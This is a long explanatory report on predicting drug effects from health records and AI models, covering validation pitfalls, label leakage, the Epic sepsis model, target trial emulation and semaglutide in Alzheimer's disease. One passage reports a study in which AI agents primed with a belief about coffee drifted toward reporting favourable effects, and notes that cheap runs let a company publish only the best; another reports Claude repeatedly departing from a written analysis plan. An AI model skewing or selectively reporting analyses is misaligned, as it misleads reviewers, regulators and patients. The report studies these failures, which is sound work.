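Researchers can also take a model trained on millions of ordinary health records, such as Curiosity-0826-4B, and train it further on a few hundred patients with a rare disease. The model has already learned how diagnoses, tests and ages relate, so it has less to learn from the new patients. This may improve predictions of how the disease will progress, but researchers can learn little about a new drug this way, because few or none of the patients in the original records took it.

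Hussein Ezzeldin, a senior policy adviser at the FDA, told a conference in June 2026 that AI models are good at finding patterns but "not good at finding rare events", as Eglovitch reported in *DIA* (2026). He gave no figures, but one reason is false positives, which also affect the phenotype algorithms described earlier. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, a model with 99% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would find 99 of the 100 cases among a million people, but it would also wrongly flag about 1,000 others. The model could still be useful for finding patients to invite into a trial, because a doctor would need to check only about 11 flagged people to find each true case.

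A model trained on real patients can generate any number of synthetic ones, but they contain no new information about the drug. Suppose 10 of 20 real patients respond to a treatment. The response rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 72%. If a model generates 2,000 synthetic patients from these 20, about 1,000 will respond. An analyst who counts them as real patients will report an interval of 48% to 52%, which is too narrow because the evidence still comes from only 20 people.

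Synthetic patients have better uses, such as testing software or letting other researchers explore data without seeing anyone's real record. In the pre-eclampsia study, for example, researchers used about 1.6 million synthetic records to calculate how many real women's records a new model would need.

### The 2026 debate on rare diseases

In February 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on treatments tailored to specific genetic defects, some of which affect only a handful of people. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the agency expects that developers will often rely on one study with an external control, plus a plan to collect confirmatory evidence after approval.

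In *Do the math*, Pitts, Pearl and colleagues (2026) argue that the FDA should make more use of causal inference. As scientists divide diseases by genetic cause, the number of patients with each one falls, which Pitts and colleagues call "denominator collapse". Some drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, suit fewer than 10% of those who have it. A large trial may be impossible, and giving a placebo to a dying child may be wrong. They say causal methods can help by combining trial data with health records and estimating what would have happened to each patient without treatment. They argue that this does not lower standards, because the methods require researchers to state their assumptions openly.

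The International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology (ISPE, 2026), whose members study drugs with these methods, is more cautious about the smallest groups. In its comments on the draft, it supports causal methods for external controls in general but warns that they may be inappropriate for extremely rare diseases because the samples are too small. It suggests that outside data might then serve only as context. It also points out that untreated patients, the draft's natural comparison group, may be hard to find because most people with a rare disease receive some care.

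ISPE has the stronger argument about statistics. Causal inference can show researchers which differences between patients to adjust for, but with ten patients they can adjust for at most one or two. Pitts and colleagues give no example in which these methods measured a drug's effect in so few people.

The case for relying on a small number of patients is strongest when the disease is predictable and the drug works very well. If only 10% of untreated children survive to the age of two, the chance that at least nine out of ten would survive without an effective treatment is about one in 100 million. A simple comparison is then enough to show that the drug works, provided that the treated children would otherwise have had the same outlook as the untreated ones. But if the drug raises survival from 50% to 60%, about six of the ten treated children will survive, and there is a 38% chance that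 at least six would have survived without it.

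## What counts as validating such a model?

Validating a model means testing it on data that were not used to build it. A good result is stronger evidence when those data differ more from the training data.

| Test | What researchers do | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out patients | Set aside a random fifth of the patients before training, then test on them | The model's patterns also hold for other patients at the same hospitals in the same years |
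| Later period | Train on 2015–2020 and test on 2021–2022 | The patterns have survived recent changes in treatment and coding |
| Other hospitals or countries | Run the finished model on another institution's records | The patterns do not depend on one hospital's patients and habits |
| Prospective test | Run the model on live records and store each prediction before anyone knows the outcome | The model works with the incomplete data that staff have at the time |

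Validation is internal when a model is tested on held-out patients, and external when it is tested on a later period or at other hospitals. Even a model that passes a prospective test may not help patients. To find out whether it does, researchers could let randomly chosen wards use it and compare their patients' outcomes with those on other wards.

*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* found that fewer than half of the studies of intensive care models for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) reported external validation, and prospective tests were rare. Many of the studies also relied on the same few public databases, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

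One external test is not enough either. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* combined eight studies of models that predict sepsis up to four hours ahead. The average AUC was 0.89, but the expected range for a new setting was 0.63 to 0.98.

### Ranking patients and predicting their risks

The AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients (discrimination). The predicted risks can still be too high or too low (poor calibration).

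Suppose a model gives six patients risks of death of 60%, 50%, 40%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and the patients with risks of 60% and 40% die. There are eight ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived. In seven of them, the patient who died had the higher predicted risk, so the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. The six risks add up to 200%, which amounts to two predicted deaths, and two patients died. If every prediction were half as large, the AUC would still be 0.875, but the model would predict only one death. (A real check of calibration needs far more patients.)

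The model in *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* ranked patients well, with an AUC of 0.84 among 440 patients at a Dutch hospital, but 1.5 times as many patients had sepsis as it predicted. Good ranking may be enough for choosing which patients to invite into a trial, but calibration matters more for calculating how many patients the trial needs.

Neither property shows that a model has learned what a drug does. The model described earlier, which predicted more heart attacks among users of a useless heart drug, was perfectly calibrated in both groups. It would also rank patients better than a model that ignored treatment, and it would pass all four tests wherever doctors prescribed the same way.

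### How a model can pass a test it should fail

Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied leakage from the future in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* by deliberately giving a model information that nobody would have had at the time of the prediction. Using records of 180,640 patients, they predicted who would die during a hospital stay from that stay's diagnosis codes alone. The AUC was 0.976, higher than that of published models with much more information about each patient.

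The codes worked so well because hospitals finalise them after the patient has left or died. The strongest predictors included codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. The database's documentation warns against using the codes in this way, but of 92 published studies that used the database or its predecessor to predict events within a stay, 37 did so. Some hospitals flag conditions that were present on admission, but staff add the flag only after they have assigned the codes. Ramadan and colleagues advise developers to use only data that the hospital's system had stored by the time of the prediction.

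If researchers randomly split hospital admissions instead of patients, a patient with several admissions can appear in both the training and test data, and the model may score well by identifying that person. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* measured this effect in brain-wave recordings of people with and without depression. The AUC was 0.9996 when segments from the same person appeared in both sets and 0.939 when they did not. Health records contain different data, but rare combinations of diagnoses can also identify a patient.

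In the experiment by Ramadan and colleagues, one of the more useful codes for predicting death was the code for a scratch on the surface of the eye. They suggest that staff tend to record such minor problems when a patient is otherwise stable. Testing on held-out patients from the same hospital cannot expose a model's reliance on such recording habits, because the same staff wrote those patients' records.

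A model can gradually lose accuracy as diagnosis codes and treatments change, which is called drift. US hospitals replaced the ICD-9 diagnosis codes with the more detailed ICD-10 in October 2015. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* warns that such a switch can break the continuity of the data, and notes that COVID-19 had no code before 2020. If a new drug halves the death rate from a disease, a model trained on older records will predict too many deaths.

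A language model's training data may include a trial's results, in which case a test on that trial partly measures memory. Researchers can avoid this by using only trials that reported after the training data end, but very few such trials exist for the newest models.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

One of the best-documented failures of external validation involves a model that predicts sepsis in hospital patients. It was not built for drug development, but it used ordinary health records. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it, and its developer, the records company Epic, reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

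*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for the model across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), although it raised an alert for 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

The difference came largely from how Epic had defined the outcome. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated each one to when a doctor intervened. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised.

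Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered in 77,582 stays at the same hospital:

| Predictions included | AUC |
|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before doctors had also ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 |

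Before doctors acted, the model was slightly worse than guessing. Some of the drop may instead be because less information is available so early in a stay.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on live data from 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. The improvement agrees with Epic's own figures for the new version.

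False alarms remained common. When the researchers set the model to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The score needed to catch that share was 14 out of 100 in one health system and 37 in another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or raise too many alerts. The researchers also excluded the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases that developed in the patient's first hour before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable for them.

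A model in use can also affect the outcome it is tested against. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and both orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after hospitals introduced the new version, which makes this less of a concern. They did not test whether the alerts saved lives. As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations used the new version, but more than 100 still used the original.

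### Hiding the drug from the model

Drug companies would like to simulate a trial before paying for it. A simulator can seem accurate without having learned anything about the drug, because it has learned how patients with a disease usually respond. Koyun (2026) tested for this in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* by comparing each model with a copy whose input left out which drug the trial had tested.

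The data come from the trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov and contain no health records. Koyun extracted 9,996 contrasts from 7,207 completed phase 2 and 3 trials. A contrast is the result in a treated group minus the result in its comparison group. If 30% of patients recover on a drug and 20% on placebo, the contrast is 10 percentage points.

The copy of each model still received the disease, the outcome, the entry criteria and the type of comparison group, but not the name or description of the treatment. Koyun then calculated

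$$\text{interventional skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error with the drug shown}}{\text{average squared error with the drug hidden}}$$

A score of 0.2 means showing the model the drug reduces its error by a fifth. A score of zero means the drug makes no difference, and a negative score means the model does better without it.

One model was trained only on registry entries with results posted before 2023. The others were general-purpose language models that were given each trial's protocol. The main test used 878 contrasts from trials with results posted in 2023 or later. The middle columns of the table show the share of error each model removed, compared with predicting the average effect for every trial.

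| Model | Error removed, drug shown | Error removed, drug hidden | Interventional skill (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry-trained model | 21% | 30% | −0.12 (−0.21 to −0.05) |
| Claude Sonnet 5, a frontier model | 57% | 46% | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 29% | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | 36% | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.15) |

Every model looks useful when it is shown the drug, but the registry-trained model did better when the drug was hidden. Koyun interprets that model's negative score as no detectable skill, because most of the negative value came from how the model combined the drug's description with other text. Alternative designs scored between −0.05 and −0.01. Giving the model results from earlier trials of the same drug did not help either.

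Claude Sonnet 5 did make some use of information about the drug. In tests with slightly fuller prompts, swapping the treated and comparison groups reversed the direction of its prediction in 86% of cases. Replacing the drug with an unrelated one made its predictions worse than hiding the drug did. The model was also overconfident, since its 90% intervals contained the true result only 70% of the time.

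These scores are lower bounds on how much the models use information about the treatment, because the rest of a protocol often reveals the drug. With the drug hidden, a language model still guessed the right class of drug 45% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. The scores therefore measure only what the specific drug adds to what the model can already infer.

It is also unclear how much of the language models' skill comes from memorized trial results. Claude Sonnet 5's training data run to January 2026 and could include the results of any of the test trials. Llama's training data end in December 2023, so Koyun could test it on 217 contrasts from trials that finished and reported after that. Llama scored 0.01 (−0.10 to 0.12) on these contrasts and 0.10 (0.01 to 0.19) on the others. The intervals are too wide to show whether memorization explains the difference.

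Hiding the drug from the model would be a much weaker test if the model were trained on health records, because confounding alone can make the drug a useful predictor. The useless heart drug would pass, since knowing who took it helps the model identify patients with severe disease.

### Do other analysts get the same answer?

A study is reproducible if other people can run the same analysis on the same data and get the same result. This requires a protocol fixed in advance, the code and the exact version of the data. A reproducible study can still be wrong, since anyone who correctly repeats an analysis with immortal time bias will get the same false benefit.

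In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent try to reproduce 20 published studies based on a US cancer registry. The agent read each paper, wrote its own code and checked 2,190 claims. It reproduced 77.4% of them, with numerical results counted as reproduced if they came within 5% of the published figure. About 60% of the 420 failures were due to the data, usually because the original version was no longer available. Another 11% occurred because the original paper did not describe the analysis precisely enough, and a similar share because the agent made a mistake.

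Analysts given the same data and question can reach different answers by making different reasonable choices. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes a study in which 73 human teams tested one hypothesis about social policy on the same data and disagreed about the direction of the effect. AI agents also make different choices. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), they used different regression methods and adjusted for different numbers of characteristics, even though the researchers had specified the quantity to estimate.

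An analyst's beliefs can influence these choices. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) asked AI agents to use a US health survey to study how coffee affects health. They gave some agents the belief that coffee is beneficial and others the belief that it is harmful, and told all of them to be rigorous. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. The two groups began with almost the same results, but the agents with the favourable belief ended up reporting more favourable effects. The gap widened as the agents decided what to try next, and widened again when they chose what to report.

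The researchers found similar gaps on three other questions. Across all four questions, 86% of the reports passed an AI review for major errors, and 31 of a sample of 40 were approved by most of the human experts who reviewed them. Each analysis cost about $1.68, so a company could run 1,000 analyses of its drug for less than $2,000 and publish only the most favourable one. A reviewer who saw only that report might find nothing wrong with it.

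The same low cost makes it practical to check whether a result is unusual. Miao and colleagues propose having many agents analyse the data and calculating the share of analyses whose result is at least as extreme as the published one. If only three of 100 reasonable analyses find a benefit that large, readers should ask why the company chose that analysis.

Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that the cancer registry studies were less sensitive to such choices. Their system flagged 55 of the 579 findings it had fully reproduced (9.5%) because a different choice might change a main conclusion. Experts reviewed ten of these, dismissed nine and found that one needed more work. This is reassuring, but most of the 20 studies measured how common cancers were or how long patients survived. Estimates of a drug's effect depend on more choices, such as the comparison group and which characteristics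 to adjust for.

### Automated trial emulation

TrialGenie, introduced in 2025, is a system of AI agents that reads a trial's protocol, finds matching patients in health records and runs the analysis (*TrialCalibre*, 2026). Several later studies tested individual parts of this process.

In *From study design to executable code*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) use a language model only to read a description of a study and fill in a form with the study period, follow-up window, propensity score method and outcome model. Fixed rules then turn the form into code that any hospital using the OMOP data model can run. The researchers compared eight language models on published trial emulations. The models got 93% to 97% of the entries right on 15 studies that had used OMOP, and 82% to 95% on 15 other studies.

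The models had the most trouble with the follow-up window, which they got right in 53% to 93% of cases on the 15 studies that had not used OMOP. A mistake here is serious because starting follow-up at the wrong point can create immortal time. The system shows the form to a researcher before it writes any code, so the researcher can catch such errors.

Finding the right patients is harder. The Mayo Clinic system that Li and colleagues built for this task got every part of the patient groups right in 95.1% of attempts across three complex synthetic databases. The rate was 60.4% when the AI had to search for the same written guidance itself. These results came after the researchers clarified one requirement of each study. Across all the databases, including a simpler one, the clarification led the system to correct 19 analyses but introduce errors into 11 that had been correct.

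A detailed plan does not guarantee a correct analysis. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude data from a published study of eye disease and a written plan based on its methods. They ran the analysis nine times. One run failed completely, four gave a hazard ratio close to the published 1.43, and four gave 1.22 to 1.26. The plan said to leave the number of injections out of the statistical model, but Claude often included it.

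Repeating an analysis may not reveal an error either, because several runs can make the same mistake. When Claude had to write its own plan, six of the nine runs left out the same 184 eyes because of the same coding error. Wu and colleagues conclude that an expert must check the code.

Other systems build in more checks. *ProCARE* (2026) describes a system that accepts a claim in the final report only if it comes with a record of the supporting evidence. In tests on 36 liver cancer tasks, this requirement made its claims easier to trace than those of other AI systems. Tracing a claim to its source can expose an invented number, but it can't reveal confounding.

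*TrialCalibre* proposes a system that would automatically check an emulation's estimate. It would first emulate a completed trial and measure how far its estimate was from the trial's result. It would then use that difference to adjust the estimate from a second emulation, which addresses a related question that no trial has answered. So far the system is only a design without results, and it assumes that both emulations have similar biases. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) points out that the decisive check on an emulation is the trial it imitates, and that no such trial exists for a new use of a drug.

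## How often do findings from records agree with randomised trials?

Researchers can check a record-based method by comparing its results with those of a randomised trial on the same question. The best-known project of this kind is RCT-DUPLICATE, run by a Harvard team with FDA funding. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the project's results for 32 trials. Results from insurance claims were usually close to the trial's when the researchers could imitate it closely, but agreement was much weaker when they could not.

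### RCT-DUPLICATE

The trials tested drugs for conditions such as diabetes, blood clots, heart disease, osteoporosis and lung disease. The team included only trials whose treatments, outcomes and main entry criteria it could find in claims data. It also required enough patients in the data to match the trial's statistical power.

For each trial, the researchers searched up to three US databases for people who met the entry criteria and had just started one of the two drugs. Ten trials used a placebo, which would not appear in these databases, so the researchers substituted a drug that they expected to have no effect on the outcome. They matched the groups on propensity scores built from over 100 characteristics and registered each protocol before comparing outcomes. In most analyses, they followed patients only while those patients stayed on the drug.

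They judged agreement in three ways:

- **Significance agreement:** the two results lead to the same conclusion about statistical significance, in the same direction.
- **Estimate agreement:** the estimate from claims lies within the trial's 95% confidence interval.
- **Standardised difference agreement:** the gap between the results is small enough to be chance, meaning that $z$ is between −1.96 and 1.96.

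$$z = \frac{\hat{\theta}_{\text{trial}} - \hat{\theta}_{\text{claims}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{trial}}^2 + s_{\text{claims}}^2}}$$

Here $\hat{\theta}$ is usually the logarithm of the hazard ratio and $s$ is its standard error. For example, the LEADER trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide found a hazard ratio of 0.87 (0.78 to 0.97) for major heart events. The claims data gave 0.82 (0.76 to 0.87), so $z$ is 0.90 and the pair passes all three tests.

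| Measure | All 32 trials | 16 close imitations | 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Significance agreement | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Estimate agreement | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Standardised difference agreement | 75% | 88% | 69% |

The 75% agreement on significance includes 19 percentage points where agreement was only partial. In these cases, both studies showed that a drug was no worse than its comparator, but the claims data also suggested that it was better. In ONTARGET, a trial of blood pressure drugs, the hazard ratio was 1.01 (0.94 to 1.09), but in the claims data it was 0.83 (0.77 to 0.90), which would have misled a company looking for a better drug.

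The standardised difference has the opposite weakness, because an imprecise study passes easily. The kidney disease trial DAPA-CKD found a large benefit, with a ratio of 0.61 (0.51 to 0.72). The claims data gave 0.80 (0.52 to 1.26), an interval too wide to show whether the drug worked, yet the pair passed. The correlation is also fragile, since removing one or two unusual trials moved it to anywhere between 0.44 and 0.86.

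Estimate agreement is easier to interpret because it has benchmarks. If someone repeated a trial exactly, at the same size, the new estimate would fall inside the original trial's 95% interval about 83% of the time. Guessing "no difference" every time would have scored 44%, because 14 of the 32 trials' intervals include it. The claims estimates before propensity score matching would have scored about 41%. The 66% is therefore well above guessing but below what a second trial would achieve. The close imitations did about as well as a second trial would.

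### Later replications, including cancer

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 106 comparisons from 49 studies, covering a wider range of diseases and data sources, in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*. The correlation between the emulations' results and the trials' results was 0.58 (0.43 to 0.69), and estimate agreement was 69%. For the 62 emulations that most closely matched their trials, the correlation was 0.83 and estimate agreement was 79%.

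On average, the emulations were almost unbiased. Dividing each emulation's ratio by the trial's gave a mean of 0.97 (0.92 to 1.03). But a company testing one drug relies on a single estimate, and only 59% of the estimates were within 20% of the trial's. An earlier analysis of 29 reviews, *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, also found that the typical difference was small, but the difference was extreme in 43% of the comparisons.

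Some kinds of study differed from the trials in a consistent direction. The emulations' ratios were 9% lower than the trials' for major heart events and 11% lower for studies based on claims. Because the outcomes are harmful, a lower ratio means that the drug looked better than it did in the trial, although Wang and colleagues call this underestimating the effect. In respiratory disease, the ratios were 20% higher, so drugs looked worse.

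All 106 comparisons came after the trial's publication, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a publicly registered protocol. The researchers could have adjusted their methods, perhaps without meaning to, until their results matched the trial's. Wang and colleagues cite an older analysis of 16 comparisons in which the record study came out before the trial. Those studies exaggerated the treatments' effect on deaths, with a ratio of ratios of 1.31 (1.03 to 1.65). Many older studies also had design errors such as immortal time, so knowing the trial's result explains only part of the difference between the two sets of comparisons.

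Cancer accounts for 19 of the 106 comparisons. The RCT-DUPLICATE team's newer attempt to reproduce FLAURA, a lung cancer trial with a hazard ratio of 0.80 (0.64 to 1.00), shows how much the choice of data can matter. The estimates were 0.78 (0.71 to 0.85), 0.97 (0.51 to 1.85) and 2.93 (2.11 to 4.07), according to the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026). The first would have supported the drug, while the last would have suggested that it nearly tripled the risk.

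The team blames data that were unfit for the question. The problems included too few patients, groups that remained unbalanced, and immortal time among people who started treatment before 2018. Researchers can check for all of these without knowing the trial's result, but a company that had bought only the worst dataset and skipped the checks would have had no warning. The team has 12 more cancer trials under way.

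### Bias or a different question?

When claims and a trial disagree, the claims may be biased, or the two studies may have asked different questions. Both happened in RCT-DUPLICATE.

IMPACT, a trial of inhalers for the lung disease COPD, is the clearest case of a trial and a claims study addressing different questions. Patients had to give up their usual inhalers when they entered the trial. Anyone who had been doing well on a drug and was assigned to a group without it could get worse, which would make the group that kept it look better. This design is labelled "take-away-what-works" in the webinar's slides. Doctors rarely withdraw treatment like this, so the claims study could not reproduce it. The ratio was 0.85 (0.80 to 0.90) in the trial and 1.13 (1.04 to 1.23) in the claims.

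A study of records and a trial can also answer different questions because patients stay on treatment for different lengths of time. In three trials, mostly of osteoporosis drugs, the benefit took time to appear. The trials lasted two to three years, but patients in the claims data typically stayed on treatment for only 4 to 18 months. The results from the claims data may be correct for people who soon stop taking the drug.

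The disagreement with SAVOR-TIMI looks more like bias. This trial of a diabetes drug found no effect on major heart events, with a hazard ratio of 1.00 (0.89 to 1.12), while the analysis of insurance claims found 0.81 (0.76 to 0.86). The claims analysis compared an expensive new drug with a cheap old one. People who get the expensive drug are probably richer and healthier, and claims contain little information about income.

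*Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* reanalyses the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs and argues that the results differed because the trials and the records studies addressed different questions. Three features explained much of the disagreement: treatment that began in hospital, patients stopping their usual drugs, and delayed effects. But when Wang and colleagues looked for such patterns across their 106 pairs, their final model explained only about 10% of the variation. This may be because the trials in RCT-DUPLICATE had more of these features than most trials do.

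The better results for close imitations do not prove that records and trials disagree only when they address different questions. Wang and Schneeweiss defined "close" after the main analysis, and their definition excludes comparisons in which they expected confounding by wealth, such as SAVOR-TIMI. The "not close" group therefore includes comparisons with suspected bias as well as those that addressed a different question. Even a close imitation can disagree with its trial by chance, and the trial may be the one in error. EINSTEIN-PE found a ratio of 1.12 for an anticoagulant, compared with 0.67 in claims data, but a sister trial of the same drug found 0.68.

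Control outcomes, whose true relation to the drugs was already known, did little to identify the emulations that disagreed with their trials. They came out as expected in 29 of 35 checks. Four of the five emulations that disagreed most with their trials passed their check, and five of the six that failed one still agreed strongly with the trial. Each study had only one or two control outcomes, so this is weak evidence about how well the method works, but a company should not be much reassured when a study passes such a check.

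The cause of a disagreement between records and a trial matters less to a company trying to predict its trial's result than it does to a doctor, because the company's forecast is wrong whatever the cause.

### Predicting trials that had not finished

To rule out hindsight, the RCT-DUPLICATE team also predicted the results of seven trials that were still running. Six had results by April 2026.

| Trial | What it compared | Prediction from claims | Trial result |
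|---|---|---|---|
| CAROLINA | Two diabetes drugs, heart events | 0.91 (0.79–1.05) | 0.98 (0.84–1.14) |
| PRONOUNCE | Two prostate cancer drugs, heart events | 1.35 (0.94–1.93) | 1.28 (0.59–2.79) |
| SOUL | Semaglutide tablets and placebo, heart events | 0.85 (0.73–1.00) | 0.86 (0.77–0.96) |
| SEPRA | Diabetes treatments, blood sugar | 1.30 (1.16–1.44) | 1.16 (0.89–1.51) |
| GRADE | Diabetes drugs, blood sugar | 1.01 (0.87–1.17) | 0.79 (0.72–0.88) |
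| COBRRA-VTE | Two anticoagulants, bleeding | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 0.44 (0.31–0.63) |

The most impressive prediction was for SOUL, which tested whether semaglutide tablets prevent heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths in people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. Before adjustment, the ratio in the claims data was 0.54, which would mean the drug nearly halved the risk. Adjustment brought it to 0.85, almost exactly what the trial found. A company could have used the prediction to decide whether to run the trial and how large to make it.

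The other comparisons are more mixed. PRONOUNCE stopped early, and its confidence interval is so wide that almost any prediction would have agreed with it. The prediction for COBRRA-VTE was right about which drug was safer but understated its advantage, and the prediction for GRADE missed a difference that the trial found. The team suspects that the GRADE prediction was wrong because clinics measure blood sugar and adjust doses differently from trials.

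The team next plans to use completed trials to correct estimates for new uses, as in the TrialCalibre proposal described earlier. This relies on both studies having similar errors, which the slides call an "untestable assumption". In one test, the team used a trial of injected semaglutide to correct an estimate for the tablets. Weighting patients and matching them gave small errors in opposite directions, so the correction would have raised or lowered the estimate depending on the method.

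### The Mayo Clinic heart failure study

*Advancing efficacy prediction for electronic health records based emulated trials* (Zong, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), a Mayo Clinic study, used the records of 59,102 patients with heart failure to predict the outcomes of heart failure trials. The study started from 266 completed phase 3 trials and ended with 17 drugs, all already on sale for some purpose. Two experts had to agree on whether each drug had helped in its trial, and they judged that seven had and ten had not.

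For each drug, the researchers compared patients who took it alongside standard treatment with patients who had standard treatment alone. They used 11 blood tests, such as BNP, which rises when the heart is under strain, and estimated whether the drug made a normal result more likely. They then combined the answer with a separate model's prediction of how many of 25 heart failure genes the drug would affect:

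$$\text{score} \propto \frac{\text{odds ratio}}{1 + \text{odds ratio}} \times \text{number of genes}$$

A prediction therefore counted as correct if it gave a helpful drug a higher score than an unhelpful one. It did not need to include the number of deaths a drug would prevent, or even the size of its effect on a blood test.

The health records alone did little better than guessing, with an average AUC of 0.56. Seven of the drugs were helpful and ten were unhelpful, which gives 70 pairs of one helpful and one unhelpful drug. An AUC of 0.56 means ranking the helpful drug higher in about 39 of those pairs, compared with 35 by guessing. Adding the gene predictions raised the average to 0.83, or about 58 pairs. Both averages are probably too high because they use whichever patient group worked best for each blood test.

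Most of the improvement must come from the gene count. In the formula, an odds ratio of 2 raises a drug's score by only a third compared with an odds ratio of 1, while the number of genes ranged from 1 for rosuvastatin to 24 for dexamethasone. When the records showed no significant effect, the researchers treated the odds ratio as neutral, so the drug's ranking depended on its gene count. The paper mainly compares the combined score with the records alone, although the obvious comparison would be with the gene count alone.

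*How Mayo Clinic researchers are using algorithms to predict drug efficacy* (Catherman, 2025) attributes the widely quoted accuracy of 89% to Zong, along with a figure of about 70% for records alone. No number of correct answers out of 17 gives 89%. The 89% could be an AUC, since ranking 62 of 70 pairs correctly gives 88.6%. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mayo Clinic tests AI to predict drug efficacy for heart failure* reported that all 17 predictions were right, which fits neither figure.

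Answering "no benefit" for every drug would be correct for 10 of the 17, or 59%. Even if the system had got 15 right, the 95% interval would run from about 64% to 99%, so its true accuracy could be only slightly better than 59%. In an article from the Mayo Clinic, Zong says the system can predict a drug's effect "without a randomized controlled trial". The paper, however, says it would be premature to draw firm conclusions from 17 drugs.

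Blood test results are easier to study as outcomes than deaths or hospital stays. Many more patients have a test result than die, and test results can change within weeks. But a drug can improve a test result without helping the patient, as happened with semaglutide in Alzheimer's disease.

### Semaglutide and Alzheimer's disease

Semaglutide belongs to a class of diabetes and obesity drugs called GLP-1 receptor agonists. In December 2020, Novo Nordisk (2020), which makes it, announced phase 3 trials in Alzheimer's disease. The company based the decision on animal studies, real-world evidence, and new analyses of its trials in heart disease. Cummings, Atri and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy and safety of oral semaglutide 14 mg (flexible dose)*, summarise the evidence in people with type 2 diabetes, which now includes later studies:

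| Evidence | People | Comparison | Ratio for dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case–control study | 176,250 | GLP-1 drugs and no GLP-1 drugs | 0.58 (0.50–0.67) |
| Target trial emulation | 1,710,995 | Semaglutide and other GLP-1 drugs | 0.80 (0.72–0.89), Alzheimer's only |
| Meta-analysis | 819,511 | GLP-1 drugs and no GLP-1 drugs | 0.72 (0.54–0.97) |
| Three randomised heart trials, pooled later | 15,280 | GLP-1 drugs and placebo | 0.47 (0.25–0.86) |

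The last row matters because it comes from randomised trials rather than records, and random assignment rules out most confounding. But its wide interval implies that there were only about 40 cases of dementia, and the researchers chose the outcome after the trials had ended.

The two Alzheimer's trials, evoke and evoke+, enrolled 3,808 people aged 55 to 85 who already had mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. All had tested positive for amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's. Half took semaglutide tablets and half took placebo. The main outcome was the two-year change in a dementia score assigned by clinicians, on which higher is worse.

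Alzheimer Europe's *Novo Nordisk announces topline results from the Evoke and Evoke+ trials* (2025) reported on 24 November 2025 that semaglutide had not slowed Alzheimer's disease. The full results appeared in *The Lancet* in March 2026. In evoke, scores worsened by 2.3 points with both semaglutide and placebo, with a difference of −0.08 (−0.35 to 0.20). In evoke+, they worsened by 2.2 points with semaglutide and 2.1 with placebo, a difference of 0.10 (−0.17 to 0.38).

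Novo Nordisk had made these trials large enough to detect a benefit of 0.44 points, about 20% less decline, and both intervals exclude a benefit that large. Among people who started with mild impairment, semaglutide did not delay dementia either. In a small substudy, several markers of Alzheimer's in the fluid around the brain and spine fell by up to 10%, but the patients did no better.

The trials tested a different claim from the one the records supported. The record studies followed people with diabetes who had no dementia and counted new diagnoses. The trials tested whether the drug slows a disease that has already begun, and only 14% of the participants had diabetes. Cummings and colleagues add that the record studies often covered longer periods of treatment, and that their patients probably had more inflammation, which the drug might reduce. The record studies also relied on dementia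 diagnoses in ordinary records, and some of those diagnoses would have been for other kinds of dementia.

So semaglutide may still prevent dementia in people with diabetes. But confounding could also produce these associations, and the British study described earlier found no clear benefit among everyone who started a GLP-1 drug. Settling the question would take a large prevention trial lasting many years.

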